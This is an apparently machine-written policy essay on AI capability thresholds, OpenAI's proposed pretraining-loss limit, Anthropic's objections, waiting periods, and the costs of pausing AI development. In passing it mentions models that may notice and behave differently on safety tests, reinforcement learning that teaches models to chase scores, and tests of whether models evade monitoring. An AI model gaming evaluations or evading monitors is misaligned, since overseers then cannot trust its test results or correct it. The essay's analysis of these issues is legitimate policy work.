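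A vaguely worded trigger can fail even when the measurement is good. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, another forum post, criticises an indicator in OpenAI's safety framework that refers to "generational improvement" and "several months" without defining either. The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without similar safeguards.

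Companies can also treat a measure as a target. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing for the longest time horizon while investors watch. That competition pushes scores up, perhaps faster than ability improves. If a high score meant new restrictions, companies would have a reason to keep their scores low, and officials could be warned too late.

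Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to design a limit on the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Because companies would relabel their work to avoid the limit, they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up progress. Counting all work would be the hardest rule to evade, but it would leave companies no exempt computing power for safety research.

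### OpenAI's proposed limits

When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record in November 2026, he also proposed that developers across the industry agree on a limit defined by pretraining loss "and other measurements". They would not cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, and would then set the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes down.

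The proposal contains no dates, which is appropriate because OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. At the old rate, it would fall by 0.03 during an 18-month project to build a better monitor. At the new rate, it would fall by 0.23. That is nearly three times the distance from the model that began solving open mathematical problems to the far end of the range where Pachocki expects the next surprises.

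Pachocki also did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea and linked it to the White House Accord that six technology companies had signed in September. President Trump has called that agreement "morally binding", so a court could not enforce it.

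Developers can't easily compare their losses, as OpenAI acknowledges, because they use different test texts and training data. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply on 4 December. According to the Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how steeply the two companies' curves fall but not their levels. A common limit requires comparable levels, which Microsoft has shown two companies can get by sharing a test set, but the test set then becomes worth gaming. For instance, a developer near the limit could train on less code, which would keep its loss on code higher without making the model weaker at everything else.

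The larger problem is that models improve a great deal after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137, while o3 had a higher loss, 0.902, and scored 149. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

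A limit on loss could make development more dangerous. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan warns that developers would rely more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. He notes that Anthropic's larger recent models do better on automated tests for misaligned behaviour, although they may also be better at noticing the tests. Lorica highlights another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers could find better training methods while they wait and progress might then jump when the limit was lifted.

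These objections rule out a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki didn't propose one. He listed gains after pretraining as one weakness of his own measure. Kaplan would combine capability benchmarks, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, data on how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. He and Pachocki disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss.

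Plans that let developers cross a capability limit only after reaching a safety milestone share a difficulty, because safety may be harder to measure than capability. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that researchers rely on proxies because nobody can test a model in every situation, and that more capable models get better at spotting artificial tests. Pachocki expects this to worsen as loss falls. Developers could therefore reach the limit without being able to tell whether they have met the condition for crossing it.

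Kaplan also lists a delay before a company uses a new frontier model to build the next one, a rule that needs less measurement. Anthropic already waits 14 days but exempts safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. A waiting period still works when benchmarks saturate, but someone must decide which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work.

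### What the International AI Safety Report advises

In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, but they describe an "evidence dilemma" that policymakers face. Acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

They conclude that planning for several scenarios is essential, and use the OECD's four paths to show how wide the range is. They also say regulators will need to consider rules that can adapt to or withstand sudden changes in the pace of progress, especially changes in the resources that AI development requires. If training methods keep improving at the top of the estimated range, developers could match a given capability in 2030 with 10 to 100 times less computing power. There are early signs of this problem. Kaplan disclosed that most of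 the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a rule that covered only larger training runs would miss them.

Bengio and colleagues suggest reducing the uncertainty by watching how AI does on real-world tasks, how fast training methods improve, and whether qualitatively new abilities emerge. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three more indicators: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Planners could turn any of these into a trigger by attaching a threshold and an action to it, which neither document does.

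The advice to prepare for several scenarios has held up better than the trend published with it, which suggested that AI would complete tasks of several hours by 2027. METR measured three hours in May 2026. A government that had scheduled its work by the projection would have fallen behind within months, while one that had followed the advice would only have needed to recognize which scenario was happening.

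### The case against treating AI as a hazard by default

Precautions can lead to deaths if they delay useful technology. One topic on ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* was how far an 18-month pause would set back cancer cures. If AI would bring forward treatments that save 100,000 people a year, delaying them by 18 months would lead to 150,000 deaths. To prevent as many expected deaths from a disaster that would kill a million people, the pause would have to cut the chance of the disaster by 15 percentage points. For a disaster that would kill 100 million, a cut of 0.15 points would be enough. People who agree about the benefits of AI may therefore disagree about a pause because they differ over how bad the worst outcome could be.

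This is a strong argument against a long general pause, but many safeguards delay very little. Screening DNA orders does not stop anyone from using AI to look for a cancer drug. Some Americans also fear that a slowdown would let China take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. Slower American progress would give them less to follow, so the lead might shrink less than people assume.

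Preparing early also risks false alarms. Naam argues that the best-known charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work, and *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, says companies have been calling their own products dangerous since 2019. If governments keep preparing for dangers that don't arrive, people may ignore a real warning. But a precaution that costs a tenth of the damage it prevents breaks even with nine false alarms for every real one, and governments can spend less on each false alarm by starting with cheap preparations. Naam's criticism is also a reason to choose triggers that suit each harm. Benchmarks are a reasonable trigger for preparing against cyberattacks, since finding a software flaw is much like a benchmark task in that a program can check the result. They are a poor trigger for preparing for unemployment because replacing an accountant is not like a benchmark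 task in this way.

Safety rules may also protect the companies that are already ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes this criticism of Amodei's plan. He argues that if rules apply only to frontier developers, which can afford large legal teams, those developers will write the rules and shut others out. He adds that Amodei doesn't say how to control the officials who would enforce them.

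A common limit on capability has the opposite effect at first, because it stops the leader and lets others catch up. Small companies well below the limit would not have to change anything to comply. Le Pogam's objection is stronger against expensive paperwork and limits that the leading companies choose for themselves, and it also applies to voluntary pauses. Anthropic says it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knows the original date and will decide when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, which would let them check.
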